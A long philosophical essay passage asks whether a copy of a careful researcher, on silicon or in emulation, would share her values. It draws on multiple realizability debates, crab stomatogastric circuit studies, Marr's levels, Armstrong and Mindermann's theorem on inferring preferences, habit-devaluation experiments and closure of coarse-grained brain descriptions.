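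A second problem is that "abstract" has two meanings. A Turing machine is a mathematical object with unlimited memory, so its states can't be the states of any physical thing. A physical computer is abstract only in the sense that engineers leave details out of their descriptions of it. Leaving out details doesn't create new ways for something to exist. If water is H₂O, describing it as "the stuff that fills the oceans" doesn't allow any other substance to be water.

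Gualtiero Piccinini has the most developed account on the other side. He holds that computing is medium independent, meaning it depends only on certain differences in its inputs, such as differences in neurons' firing rates, and not on what the inputs are made of. Trapping mice is not medium independent, because a mousetrap has to work on mice. Polger and Shapiro reply that Piccinini sometimes defines medium independence in terms of multiple realizability, which makes his argument circular. If he means only that a computing process is sensitive to some physical properties and not to others, the same is true of causal processes in general, and the properties that matter might still be found in few materials.

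They also point out that Fodor's own example of an economic law depends on physical details. Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, holds because people spend worn or clipped coins and keep the ones that still have their full weight. The law covers many currencies, but it is about the condition of the coins.

Polger and Shapiro conclude that calling the researcher's weighing of evidence a computation doesn't settle whether a chip could do it. Settling that requires experiments to find out which physical differences affect the weighing. Polger and Shapiro don't claim to have shown that minds aren't multiply realizable.

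McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, are much friendlier to the thesis but reach a similar practical conclusion. They regard deep neural networks, the systems behind most recent progress in AI, as the most plausible artificial realizations of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. But they deny that multiple realizability makes the brain irrelevant to the study of the mind. Someone who knows the rules of chess can play with coconuts in the sand and ignore what the pieces are. But someone who had to work out the rules by watching would learn a lot from noticing that all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape. Nobody knows the rules by which the researcher weighs evidence, so even a builder who wants to copy only her functions has good reason to study her neurons.

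### Replacing neurons one at a time

In a 1980 reply to the philosopher John Searle, Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually taking the place of a person's brain cells. Each chip has the same input-output function as the cell it replaces, and the person would in all likelihood go on speaking just as before. David Chalmers later used a similar case to argue about conscious experience. Applied to the researcher's values, the argument has three premises:

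1. For any neuron in her brain, a chip could reproduce its input-output function.
2. If every chip does so, the functional organization of her brain stays the same throughout the replacement.
3. Her values and judgment depend only on that organization.

It follows that she would have the same values once chips had replaced all her neurons, and so that silicon could carry her values. The argument is appealing because it is hard to believe that replacing any particular neuron would make her stop caring about accuracy. Someone who accepts Millikan's theory could reject the third premise, because on that theory a desire depends on a history of selection that the chips lack.

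In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) challenges the premise about chips. She accepts that a mental state is defined by its function, but argues that the brain's functions are so entangled with its metabolism and chemistry that few other materials could perform them. Neurons exchange much more than the brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the thought experiment seems easy because people overlook the rest. Neurons respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through tissue without a synapse. They also have receptors for ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, so the same substance supplies energy and carries signals. Star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behavior, including startle responses.

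A neuron also changes as it works. Cao counts these internal changes as part of the neuron's output, since they affect how it will respond later. A chip that produced the right spikes today but didn't change in the right way would have the wrong input-output function over a month. A whole neuron may not even be the right unit to replace, because some dendrites produce local spikes and release transmitter nearby while having almost no effect on the rest of the cell.

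Each of these functions might be easy to reproduce by itself. But Cao thinks a substitute would need the right combination of properties, because the same parts perform many functions at once. She gives the example of a green brain. The brain's color has no function, but probably no set of materials both looks green and does everything a brain does.

Weiskopf describes an experiment that carried out one step of the replacement. In 2000, Szücs and colleagues replaced one living neuron in a small circuit taken from a lobster with an electronic neuron. They could get the hybrid circuit to produce the same overall pattern of bursts. This is evidence that a device can stand in for a neuron, but they replaced only one cell and judged success by the burst pattern, not by the slower chemical exchanges that Cao has in mind.

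One can also object that Cao's argument applies better to a brain with some chips in it than to a complete emulation. A chip has to deal with nitric oxide only if its neighbors release it or respond to it. When the whole brain is a computer model, a number can represent the concentration of nitric oxide. Cao replies that some simulations are possible only in theory. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computing, and a mind also has to keep pace with the world around it. This reply is strong if the model must include individual proteins, but much weaker if a few variables can summarize what the proteins do. Whether they can depends on how far fine detail averages out.

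Ken Aizawa and Carl Gillett have argued that a mechanism can differ in several ways and still perform the same function if the differences compensate for each other. A wire is a simple illustration. Its electrical resistance is

R = ρL/A,

where ρ depends on the material, L is the length and A is the area of the cross-section. If an engineer doubles both the length and the area, the resistance stays the same. A neuron with weaker synapses might similarly make up for them by being easier to excite. But the new wire is also four times as heavy, which matters if the wire has to hang from something. This is Cao's problem in miniature, since a change that preserves one function may disturb another that the same part performs.

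In a passage that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta holds that living, metabolizing cells may be crucial to what a nervous system does, even though its functions are multiply realized. Cells change all the time, but the patterns that matter persist, as a tornado keeps its shape while air moves through it. She suggests looking for these patterns at a middle level, above single cells and small circuits. Cao agrees that descriptions at that level would be valuable but is less confident that they exist. If Chirimuuta is right, two living brains could share a value despite many differences in detail, but it would still be uncertain whether silicon could have that value.

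Cao's doubts about multiple realizability concern the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities in restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there, and she cites neural networks that reproduce parts of human vision and hearing. For the copy, checking the statistics in a manuscript might be such a capacity, but deciding over a whole career what is worth publishing probably isn't. Cao also warns that an answer being the same whether someone speaks it or writes it down doesn't show that the problem solving behind it is multiply realizable.

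### The crab's stomach rhythm

Neuroscientists have tested some of these ideas on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It is one of the best-measured circuits in biology. Its pyloric circuit produces a rhythm in which three groups of neurons fire in turn. This circuit is a standard example of what biologists call degeneracy, in which structurally different mechanisms produce the same output.

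Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of the circuit. They simplified it to three model neurons and seven synapses, gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They then counted how many of the circuits worked:

| Test | Circuits that passed | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| The three neurons burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
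| In addition, 15 features of the rhythm fall within the range found in 99 lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that passed the stricter test included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, every property the researchers compared differed by at least a factor of three. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh had to be weak in almost every working circuit, and it is also weak in real animals.

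The details still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test. A synapse can have almost any strength only if other properties of the circuit compensate for it, in the way Aizawa and Gillett describe. A builder who copied each synapse roughly, without regard to the others, could easily produce a circuit that didn't work.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models can show that real circuits vary this much. Measurements in animals have since answered part of their criticism. In a keynote abstract for the *27th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2018), Eve Marder reported that many of the circuit's important parameters vary two- to sixfold. She concluded that each animal has probably found its own way to produce a good enough rhythm.

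Weiskopf counts the simulations as evidence of multiple realization. This is doubtful by Shapiro's standard, because all the circuits contain the same kinds of neurons and synapses in different proportions. The results are encouraging for someone who wants to emulate a brain and can't measure every synapse exactly, but they offer much less support for replacing the neurons with something else.

### The same function under which conditions

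A crab in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24°C in one summer day. In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*, Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010) warmed the ganglia of seven crabs from 7 to 23°C. The motor rhythm became about four times as fast, but each group of neurons kept its place in the cycle. To find out whether any neuron would adapt this way, they also built 1,270 model neurons with different mixtures of ion channels, all of which fired in bursts at 23.5°C. When they varied the temperature, only 60.5% of the models burst throughout the range and sped up steadily with warmth. One burst at 11°C, fired continuously at 15°C and burst again at 19°C. Testing the models only at 23.5°C would not have shown which of them would do this.

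Real circuits also differ in ways that their normal activity hides. Marder's group exposed the pyloric circuits of crabs to heat, changes in acidity, extra potassium and neuromodulators. The circuits kept working through large disturbances, but extreme ones made them "crash," and the crashes revealed differences between animals. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, classified almost 95,000 short recordings from 426 crabs under normal and disturbed conditions. In some abnormal recordings, one neuron fell silent while another kept bursting. In others, a neuron skipped beats or the whole rhythm became irregular. Cutting the nerve that supplies the circuit with neuromodulators could cause such abnormal activity, as could other disturbances.

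Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied the same problem in 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other. In every circuit, the neurons alternated almost exactly half a cycle apart. Yet blocking or strengthening a single type of ion channel could leave one circuit almost unaffected and badly disrupt another. A 2025 study of 100 model pyloric circuits, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that changes in the neurons' own ion channels disturbed the rhythm more than changes in the synapses. Even a perfect record of this circuit's synapses would therefore omit the properties to which its rhythm is most sensitive.

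Whether two circuits have the same function therefore depends on the range of conditions in which someone compares them. Let F(b, c) be what circuit b does in condition c. Two circuits have the same function over a range of conditions R if, within some tolerance,

F(b₁, c) = F(b₂, c) for every c in R.

Adding conditions to R can eliminate matches but never create them. Prinz and colleagues suggested that fewer of their model circuits might pass if they also had to work in the presence of various neuromodulators. If R included every possible physical disturbance, probably only a near duplicate of the original would match it. A claim that two mechanisms realize the same function is therefore incomplete until someone specifies R.

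For the researcher's values, R has to be wide because those values also apply to situations she has never faced. It should include a tight deadline, an offer of money and a result that undermines her life's work. It need not include a high fever, because if she became delirious, her remarks would be little evidence of what she values. If a copy failed in some other way under comparable stress, that would not mean it had different values. Exhaustion and grief are harder to classify, since part of what her colleagues admire may be that she stays careful when she is tired or upset.

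Twenty years of good reviews cover only some of these conditions. Two reviewers with equally good records might behave differently the first time someone offers them a bribe, just as two crabs with the same rhythm at 11°C may fail differently in extreme heat. Crabs at least inherit circuits that have had to work across the temperatures of their habitat. A copy of the researcher would have no such history, so its builder would need another reason to expect it to behave as she would in untested conditions.

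## Marr's three levels and the gap between choices and goals

A builder would have such a reason if the copy shared the researcher's goals, since knowing a person's goals often makes it possible to predict what she will do in a new situation. The best-known scheme for relating a goal to the mechanism that carries it out comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in *Vision* (1982) that we fully understand an information-processing device only when we can describe it at three levels.

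Marr's example is a cash register. The *computational* level covers what the device does and why. A register adds prices because addition fits what people expect of a bill. For instance, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price. A few such rules are enough to single out addition. The *algorithmic* level covers how the device does it, including how it represents numbers and the procedure it uses to combine them, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as a register full of transistors.

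### One choice at three levels

Suppose that before the researcher approves a paper from her institute, she always reruns its analysis by hand and sends the authors a list of errors. At the computational level, she chooses to rerun the analysis rather than approve the paper at once because the list lets the authors correct their mistakes before publication. At the algorithmic level, she could arrive at this choice in at least two ways. She might think through what each option would lead to and compare the results, or she might act on a single number her brain has stored for how well rerunning has turned out over the years. At the implementational level, particular neurons, synapses and neuromodulators carry out whichever procedure she uses.

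Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, distinguish Marr's levels of analysis from levels of organization, in which wholes stand above their parts. Scientists can ask Marr's computational question even about something quite small. One of their examples is a network in the brainstem that helps move the eyes to the right position. It converts signals for the eyes' velocity into signals for their position. The network computes an integral because the distance an eye has moved is the integral of its velocity over time.

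McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, likewise recasts the scheme as three kinds of question about any level of organization, which leaves the number of levels in a brain to be settled by experiment. He also objects that Marr confused leaving out detail with bringing in context. The same air valve is a choke if it sits above an engine's fuel jets and a throttle if it sits below them, and a coarser description of the valve can't show which it is. Similarly, calling a brain state "concern for accuracy" leaves out its chemistry but also relates the state to papers, errors and readers.

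The phrase "functional level" is therefore ambiguous. Someone who thinks a functional description determines a person's values may mean a computational description, which gives the person's choices and their purpose, or an algorithmic one, which also gives the steps that lead to those choices. The top level of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder is algorithmic in Marr's sense, because it includes how the brain represents and processes information.

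### Whether a value is a computational goal

Values can seem to belong at the computational level. The researcher's concern for accuracy looks like the "why" in the description of her choice, and the steps she takes to pursue it look like mere means. If so, a copy could have her values while following a different procedure on different hardware.

According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr wanted a computational description to give the function a system actually computes, while scientists who build Bayesian models of the mind describe the function it should compute and assume that the real system comes close. The function the researcher actually computes is the rule that takes her from each situation to an action, which includes her mistakes and doesn't mention a goal. The function she should compute depends on her goal, so anyone who writes it down must already know that goal. A cash register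 gets its purpose from the people who use it, but nobody else sets the researcher's purposes in this way. An observer has to infer them, and the obvious evidence is what she does.

### Goals that fit the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing someone's choices, however completely, can't by itself reveal her goals. In their model, a person's policy π is the complete rule that gives her action in every situation. Her reward function R assigns each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 according to how much she wants it. A planner p is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of her reasoning skills and biases. A planner and a reward function fit her behavior if

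p(R) = π.

The observer in this model already knows the person's whole policy, which is as much information as a perfect behavioral match would provide, so watching her for longer can't help. Even so, every reward function fits her behavior when paired with some planner, because one planner produces her policy whatever the reward function. The table gives a sensible pair and four others that fit equally well.

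| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly sensible, with human biases | High for accurate papers | She reruns analyses because she cares about accuracy |
| Produces her policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
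| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She most wants to avoid whatever she does, and never manages to |
| The sensible planner, reversed | Low for accurate papers | She wants errors in print and is systematically bad at getting them |

The last pair works because reversing a planner means feeding it the negative of whatever reward function it receives. If the reward function is also reversed, the two changes cancel out:

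(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists usually do when they face too many, doesn't help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A programmer can turn a program for any fitting pair into a program for the policy by adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three absurd pairs in the middle of the table consist of little more than the policy and a line or two of code, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

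The sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of someone's planner would contain many such facts. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgments about what counts as irrational vary between cultures, and that people's judgments of their own values can vary with the order of the questions. If so, the sensible pair contains information that isn't in the policy. They offer this part as a conjecture and don't prove it.

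The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. It is the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple in any reasonable programming language. An observer therefore can't use a preference for simplicity to determine whether the researcher wants accurate papers or inaccurate ones.

A copy that only repeated her policy would behave the same whichever pair was true. The danger arises when someone infers a goal from her behavior and gives it to a system that plans better than she does. If that goal were the reversed one, the system would achieve what she had supposedly failed to achieve, and the journals would fill with errors.

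### How far assumptions about people help

Nobody would seriously conclude that the researcher wants to publish errors. People routinely judge what others want and where they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. They call these normative assumptions and hold that nobody could derive them from observation alone. Davidson's interpreter relies on one when he assumes that creatures take suitable means to their ends. An interpretationist can therefore accept the theorem and reply that a person's goals are whatever the right principles of interpretation pick out. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that behavior fixes a person's values only in combination with those principles.

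How much the assumptions settle depends on how well they describe real people. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose each action a with a probability that grows exponentially with its value Q(a):

P(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)).

Suppose the researcher underestimates how long reviews take, and so accepts nine out of ten requests that she would do better to decline. An observer who assumes that the log odds of her choices equal the difference in their value to her would infer that accepting is worth ln 9, or about 2.2, more to her than declining. Random slips would average out over many choices, but she makes the same mistake repeatedly, so the observer takes her bad estimate for a preference for overwork.

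Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Owain Evans and colleagues instead modeled particular biases, such as shortsighted planning, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. This can work for the biases the modeler thought to include. A more flexible method starts with a model of a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behavior of someone who makes systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this method a promising first try and hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will reveal the rest.

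Assumptions like these easily rule out the absurd pairs. They help less when two sensible pairs fit, because the same caution can come from the researcher's values or from her estimates. An observer could show her the true error rates and see whether she stops rerunning the simplest analyses, but the result is informative only if she believes the figures and acts on them.

### The same choice from different algorithms

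Another way to narrow the options is to look at what happens inside the brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can fold or call, and if she calls, the better hand wins the money. She calls, which could serve either of two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his manner that his hand is better.

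The algorithms differ too. One estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could tell her goal, provided that its variables meant what they seemed to mean. The variables in a brain aren't labeled, as they are in a program. Watching Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards would also help, though the observer would again rely on assumptions about people.

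Psychologists have a more practical way to distinguish two algorithms that produce the same choices. They make the outcome of an action lose its value. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats could next press the lever, it no longer produced food. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the others.

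Withholding the food mattered because otherwise the rats could have learned by pressing that the lever now produced something disgusting. Instead, they seem to have combined two things they already knew, that pressing had produced this food and that the food was now unpleasant. The rats with an aversion to the free food served as a comparison, since any rat will press less once the food stops coming.

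### Habits and plans

Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two algorithms that could guide such behavior. A planner works through the likely consequences of each action and asks what they are worth now. A habit system keeps one stored value for each action, with no record of what the action leads to. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* compares these stored values to a look-up table. In a simple version, the stored value V changes only when the agent takes the action and receives some reward r:

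V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose that rerunning an analysis has a value of 5 for the researcher, that approving a paper at once has a value of 1, and that her learning rate is 0.1. Her institute then buys software that sends the authors the same list of errors, so her own list becomes worthless. If she plans, the value of rerunning drops to 0 as soon as she understands this, and she approves the next paper at once. If she acts on a stored value, nothing changes until she reruns an analysis and gains nothing by it. After n such trials the value is

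V = 5 × 0.9ⁿ,

which is 4.5 after one trial and still about 1.7 after ten. She will rerun sixteen more analyses before the value falls below 1.

Until the software arrived, both algorithms would have produced the same choices, even over years. But the test reveals what controls an action, not necessarily what the person cares about. The researcher who keeps rerunning analyses may care about accuracy as much as the one who stops, and may be annoyed when she notices what she is doing.

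Daw and colleagues report that moderately trained rats press a lever less for a food that has lost its value, while heavily trained rats keep pressing. Heavily trained rats still adjust if they have learned two actions for two different foods. They also seem to adjust the action closest to the reward, entering the food tray, though the evidence is weaker. Daw and colleagues explain this pattern by proposing that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each step of looking ahead adds error. Stored values need more experience but no looking ahead, so the brain relies on them after long training on a simple task.

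People have been harder to study. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with three days of training kept pressing for that snack, while those with one day pressed less. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reported five experiments in which longer training didn't produce habits. *Determining the effects of training duration* (Pool, Gera and colleagues) repeated Tricomi's task in four laboratories with more than 300 people and also found no significant effect of training. Many of the volunteers hardly changed how much they pressed after either amount of training. In an exploratory analysis, those who reported more anxiety and distress seemed to act habitually even after moderate training.

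One interpretation was that the task creates habits so quickly that further training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many volunteers still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes cost the volunteers money. Of 107 students, 71 clearly adjusted their behavior and 36 adjusted less. More students clearly adjusted after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one day (31 of 55), the opposite of what theories of habit predict. The students who adjusted less also rated the losing outcome as less unpleasant, and students who had misunderstood the instructions were more likely to keep pressing. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Pool's study and another replication, apparent habits again depended on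 how well the devaluation had worked.

This dispute is a real case of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A volunteer who keeps pressing may be doing so out of habit and no longer want the snack, or she may be planning sensibly to get a snack she still wants. The experimenters used pleasantness ratings to decide between these explanations, assuming that people report their wants accurately. That assumption seems reasonable for snacks and coins but would be less safe for a reviewer's feelings about a rival.

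The results are compatible with people having habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people fell back on old responses when they had to respond very quickly but chose correctly when they had more time. The researcher may therefore plan when she has an afternoon and act on stored values an hour before a deadline. A copy that matched her only when she had plenty of time could be much more or much less careful than she is when rushed. Her colleagues may be relying on her habit of checking, even though it isn't a value by Watson's standard.

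Some algorithms fall between these two. An agent could store which outcomes usually follow each action and combine this record with what those outcomes are worth now. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* discusses algorithms of this kind. Such an agent would pass the devaluation test without looking ahead step by step, but it might respond slowly if an action began to lead to a new outcome. To identify it, an experimenter would have to change both what the action leads to and what the outcome is worth.

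### How independent the levels are

Under Marr's scheme, two systems can make the same choices without having the same algorithm or goal. This is a reason not to skip the algorithmic level. According to *Thirty years after Marr's Vision*, some neuroscientists try to replace that level with facts about neurons, and some Bayesian modelers try to replace it with facts about the task. How much of the algorithm is part of a value depends on the theory of valuing, not on Marr's scheme. On a dispositional theory, the algorithm matters only through what it disposes a person to do, whereas on Schroeder's theory the learning rule is part of what makes something a desire.

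Critics also doubt that the levels are as separate in brains as they are in cash registers. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr listed four levels and called them "nearly independent." By 1982 he had reduced them to three, which he described as "coupled, but only loosely." He recognized that hardware influences the choice of algorithm. Connections are easy to make in a brain because nerve fibers can grow individually in three dimensions, so a brain is better suited than a conventional computer to doing many things at once. Bechtel and Shagrir add that neural details constrain what a mechanism can do as well as how it does it. Cao's examples of molecules that both carry signals and supply energy suggest that these constraints may be tight.

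Marr's claim is more convincing about understanding a system than about copying one. We can understand why the researcher reruns analyses without knowing anything about dopamine. But if Daw and colleagues are right, the choice between planning and habit depends on how much error each step of looking ahead adds, and that probably depends on the state of her neurons. A drug or a sleepless night that made her planning less reliable could make her rely on her stored values instead. She would then choose differently, although neither those values nor her opinion of what matters had changed. An engineer who wanted the copy to respond to fatigue as she does would have to include whatever produces this error. A single number for the amount of error might be enough, unless the error depends on details of individual cells that no single number can summarize.

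## Scale separation: whether fine detail can be left out

A system has scale separation when a few large-scale quantities can stand in for many small details, so that scientists can predict its large-scale behavior without following those details. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser, in which huge numbers of atoms interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field. A physicist can simulate how the modes of the light grow and decay without tracking individual atoms. Similarly, the currents in a computer chip vary continuously, but an engineer can emulate the chip by keeping track of ones and zeros. In both cases, the fine and coarse processes differ so much in size, speed or energy that the coarse ones don't depend on the particulars of the fine ones.

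Turbulent fluids have no clear gap between large and small scales. Sandberg and Bostrom hold that in such cases no one can predict large-scale behavior without simulating the entire microscale. This is a little too strong, since engineers use approximate models to predict averages such as the drag on a wing, even though they can't predict where each eddy will be. Whether detail matters therefore depends partly on what someone wants to predict.

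Scale separation could occur at several levels in the brain. A model might be able to replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse affects its target, or the positions of a substance's molecules with its concentration. Sandberg and Bostrom think it less likely that a model could replace the activity of single neurons with the activity of minicolumns, which are small columns of neurons in the cortex. In an informal poll at their workshop, most of the experts expected the cut-off to be somewhere between levels 4 and 6 of the roadmap.

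### When a coarse description is closed

Suppose, for example, that at any minute the researcher is reviewing either carefully or hurriedly. Each condition covers two finer states of her brain, a₁ and a₂ for careful reviewing and b₁ and b₂ for hurried. The table gives the chance that each state leads to each of the four in the next minute.

| From | To a₁ | To a₂ | To b₁ | To b₂ | Total to careful | Total to hurried |
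|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| a₂ | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| b₁ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| b₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two careful states differ in detail, but each has a 0.2 chance of leading to hurried work a minute later. Each hurried state has a 0.4 chance of leading back to careful work. An observer who knows only that she is being careful can therefore calculate a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72 that she will be careful two minutes later. Learning which careful state she is in wouldn't improve this prediction.

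A coarse description is closed when all the fine states in a group have the same chances of moving to each group. If P(i→k) is the probability of moving from state i to state k, the condition is that for any two states i and j in the same group, and for every group H,

Σ P(i→k) = Σ P(j→k),

where both sums run over the states k in H. Mathematicians call a chain that meets this condition lumpable.

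Suppose only the second row changes, so that a₂ leads to a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Its chance of leading to hurried work rises to 0.5, while that of a₁ is still 0.2. The description is no longer closed, because "careful" now covers two states with different chances of leading to hurried work. Their average, 0.35, would be wrong for both.

If the observer repairs this by treating a₁ and a₂ as separate groups, the hurried states b₁ and b₂ have to be separated too, because b₁ leads to a₁ three times in ten and b₂ never does. One broken row therefore means the observer has to keep all four original states. If brains were like this at every level, a builder who added one missing detail would keep finding that it required another.

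Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use closure to explain what software is. When a computer runs the command c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b and not on the spin of the electrons in its transistors. Rosas and colleagues consider a large-scale process Z that summarizes a fine-scale process X. They call Z informationally closed if the past of X is no better than the past of Z for predicting the future of Z. In symbols,

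I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. They call Z causally closed if every difference in X that matters to the future of Z is already visible in Z. They proved that these two properties always go together.

They add that closure supports conclusions about the effects of intervening on Z only when X leaves out nothing relevant. For example, a closed summary of a spike recording would not show that brain chemistry is dispensable, because the recording never included the chemistry. Some coarse descriptions also behave as if closed only from certain starting conditions and fail when something disturbs the system, just as the crab circuits worked alike only until someone heated them.

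The builder of a copy needs a description that is both closed and sufficient. A description that puts every possible brain state into a single group is closed, because the brain is certain to stay in that group, but it contains no information about what anyone values. The two requirements are connected because the researcher's values include how she would rank outcomes after reflection. If her brain and a copy match only at a grain that isn't closed, she and the copy may agree today and then reason their way to different conclusions. Closure must also hold for every argument or email that might reach her, not just for a brain left to itself.

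### Looking for closed descriptions in real brains

Exact closure is probably too much to expect of a brain, so it helps to measure how far a description falls short. In *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models* (2025), Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues define the dynamical dependence of a coarse variable Y on a fine process X as

H(Y now | past of Y) − H(Y now | past of Y and past of X),

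where H is the uncertainty that remains. The result is zero if the details of X don't help to predict Y.

They applied this measure to a simulation of five connected brain regions. They varied the strength of the coupling between regions and the amount of noise each received, then searched for the coarse variables that depended least on the details. Even the best variables depended more on the details when coupling and noise were in balance than when either dominated. Other researchers have associated such a balance with perception and thought, so a working brain may be harder to summarize than one that is too orderly or too noisy. The study can't show which biological details matter, because each simulated region was already a summary of a large population of neurons and the coarse variables were all weighted sums of the regions' activity.

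Allefeld, Atmanspacher and Wackermann (2008), in *Mental States as Macrostates Emerging from EEG Dynamics*, proposed that mental states are groups of brain states that meet the closure condition. Nobody has a general method for finding such groups, so they looked for a special kind, in which the brain stays for a long time before switching to another. Once the present group is known, the brain's earlier history then adds little to a prediction of the next one. From one recording of the brain's electrical activity, they identified groups that corresponded closely to the subject's mental states. Their candidates for this approach include moods and stages of sleep. A value is more like a feature of how the brain moves between states than like one of those states, because the researcher cares about accuracy in every mood and presumably while she is asleep.

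Recordings of single neurons also hint that fine detail can be left out. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, recorded neurons in the mouse hippocampus and repeatedly merged them into larger clusters. As the clusters grew, the distribution of their activity seemed to settle into a fixed shape, different from the bell curve that independent neurons would have produced. The neurons' activity must therefore have been related in a way that averaging did not erase. In physics, a fixed shape of this kind often means that a simple large-scale theory exists.

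But Morrell (2020), in *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, reproduced this kind of pattern with simulated neurons that were not connected to each other and only responded to a few slowly changing shared influences. This explanation might help a builder, who could try to record those few influences, but an error in one of them would affect all the neurons at once.

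### The argument from noise

Without a direct test of closure, one can argue from how much disturbance people's values already survive:

1. Uncontrolled microscopic noise constantly alters the fine details of every brain.
2. A person's values stay fairly stable while this happens.
3. If her values depended on the details that noise scrambles, they would change along with those details.
4. So her values don't depend on those details.

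The first premise has good support. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* compares several sources of noise in a detailed model of a hippocampal neuron. The largest is that a synapse sometimes releases its packet of neurotransmitter and sometimes doesn't, which alone made spike timing uncertain by about 2.5 milliseconds on average. Variation in the effects of individual packets and the random opening of ion channels mattered much less, and all the sources together produced an uncertainty of about 3 milliseconds. The second premise rests on everyday observation. The researcher's colleagues have relied on the same standards for twenty years, though no two of her days can have had the same pattern of neurotransmitter release.

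London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, recorded from the barrel cortex of living rats, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to and detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. They calculated that such amplification makes the voltage across a neuron's membrane vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus.

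They concluded that a brain with so much noise could compute reliably in only two ways. It could use a rate code, which depends on how often neurons fire and not on exactly when. Or many neurons could fire together and produce large, fast jumps in voltage that stand out from the noise. Such jumps were very rare in their recordings, so they favored the rate code. If they are right, an emulation doesn't need to reproduce the exact time of every spike. It would still need whatever sets each neuron's firing rate, including its synapses, so the result doesn't support replacing neurons with averages over whole populations.

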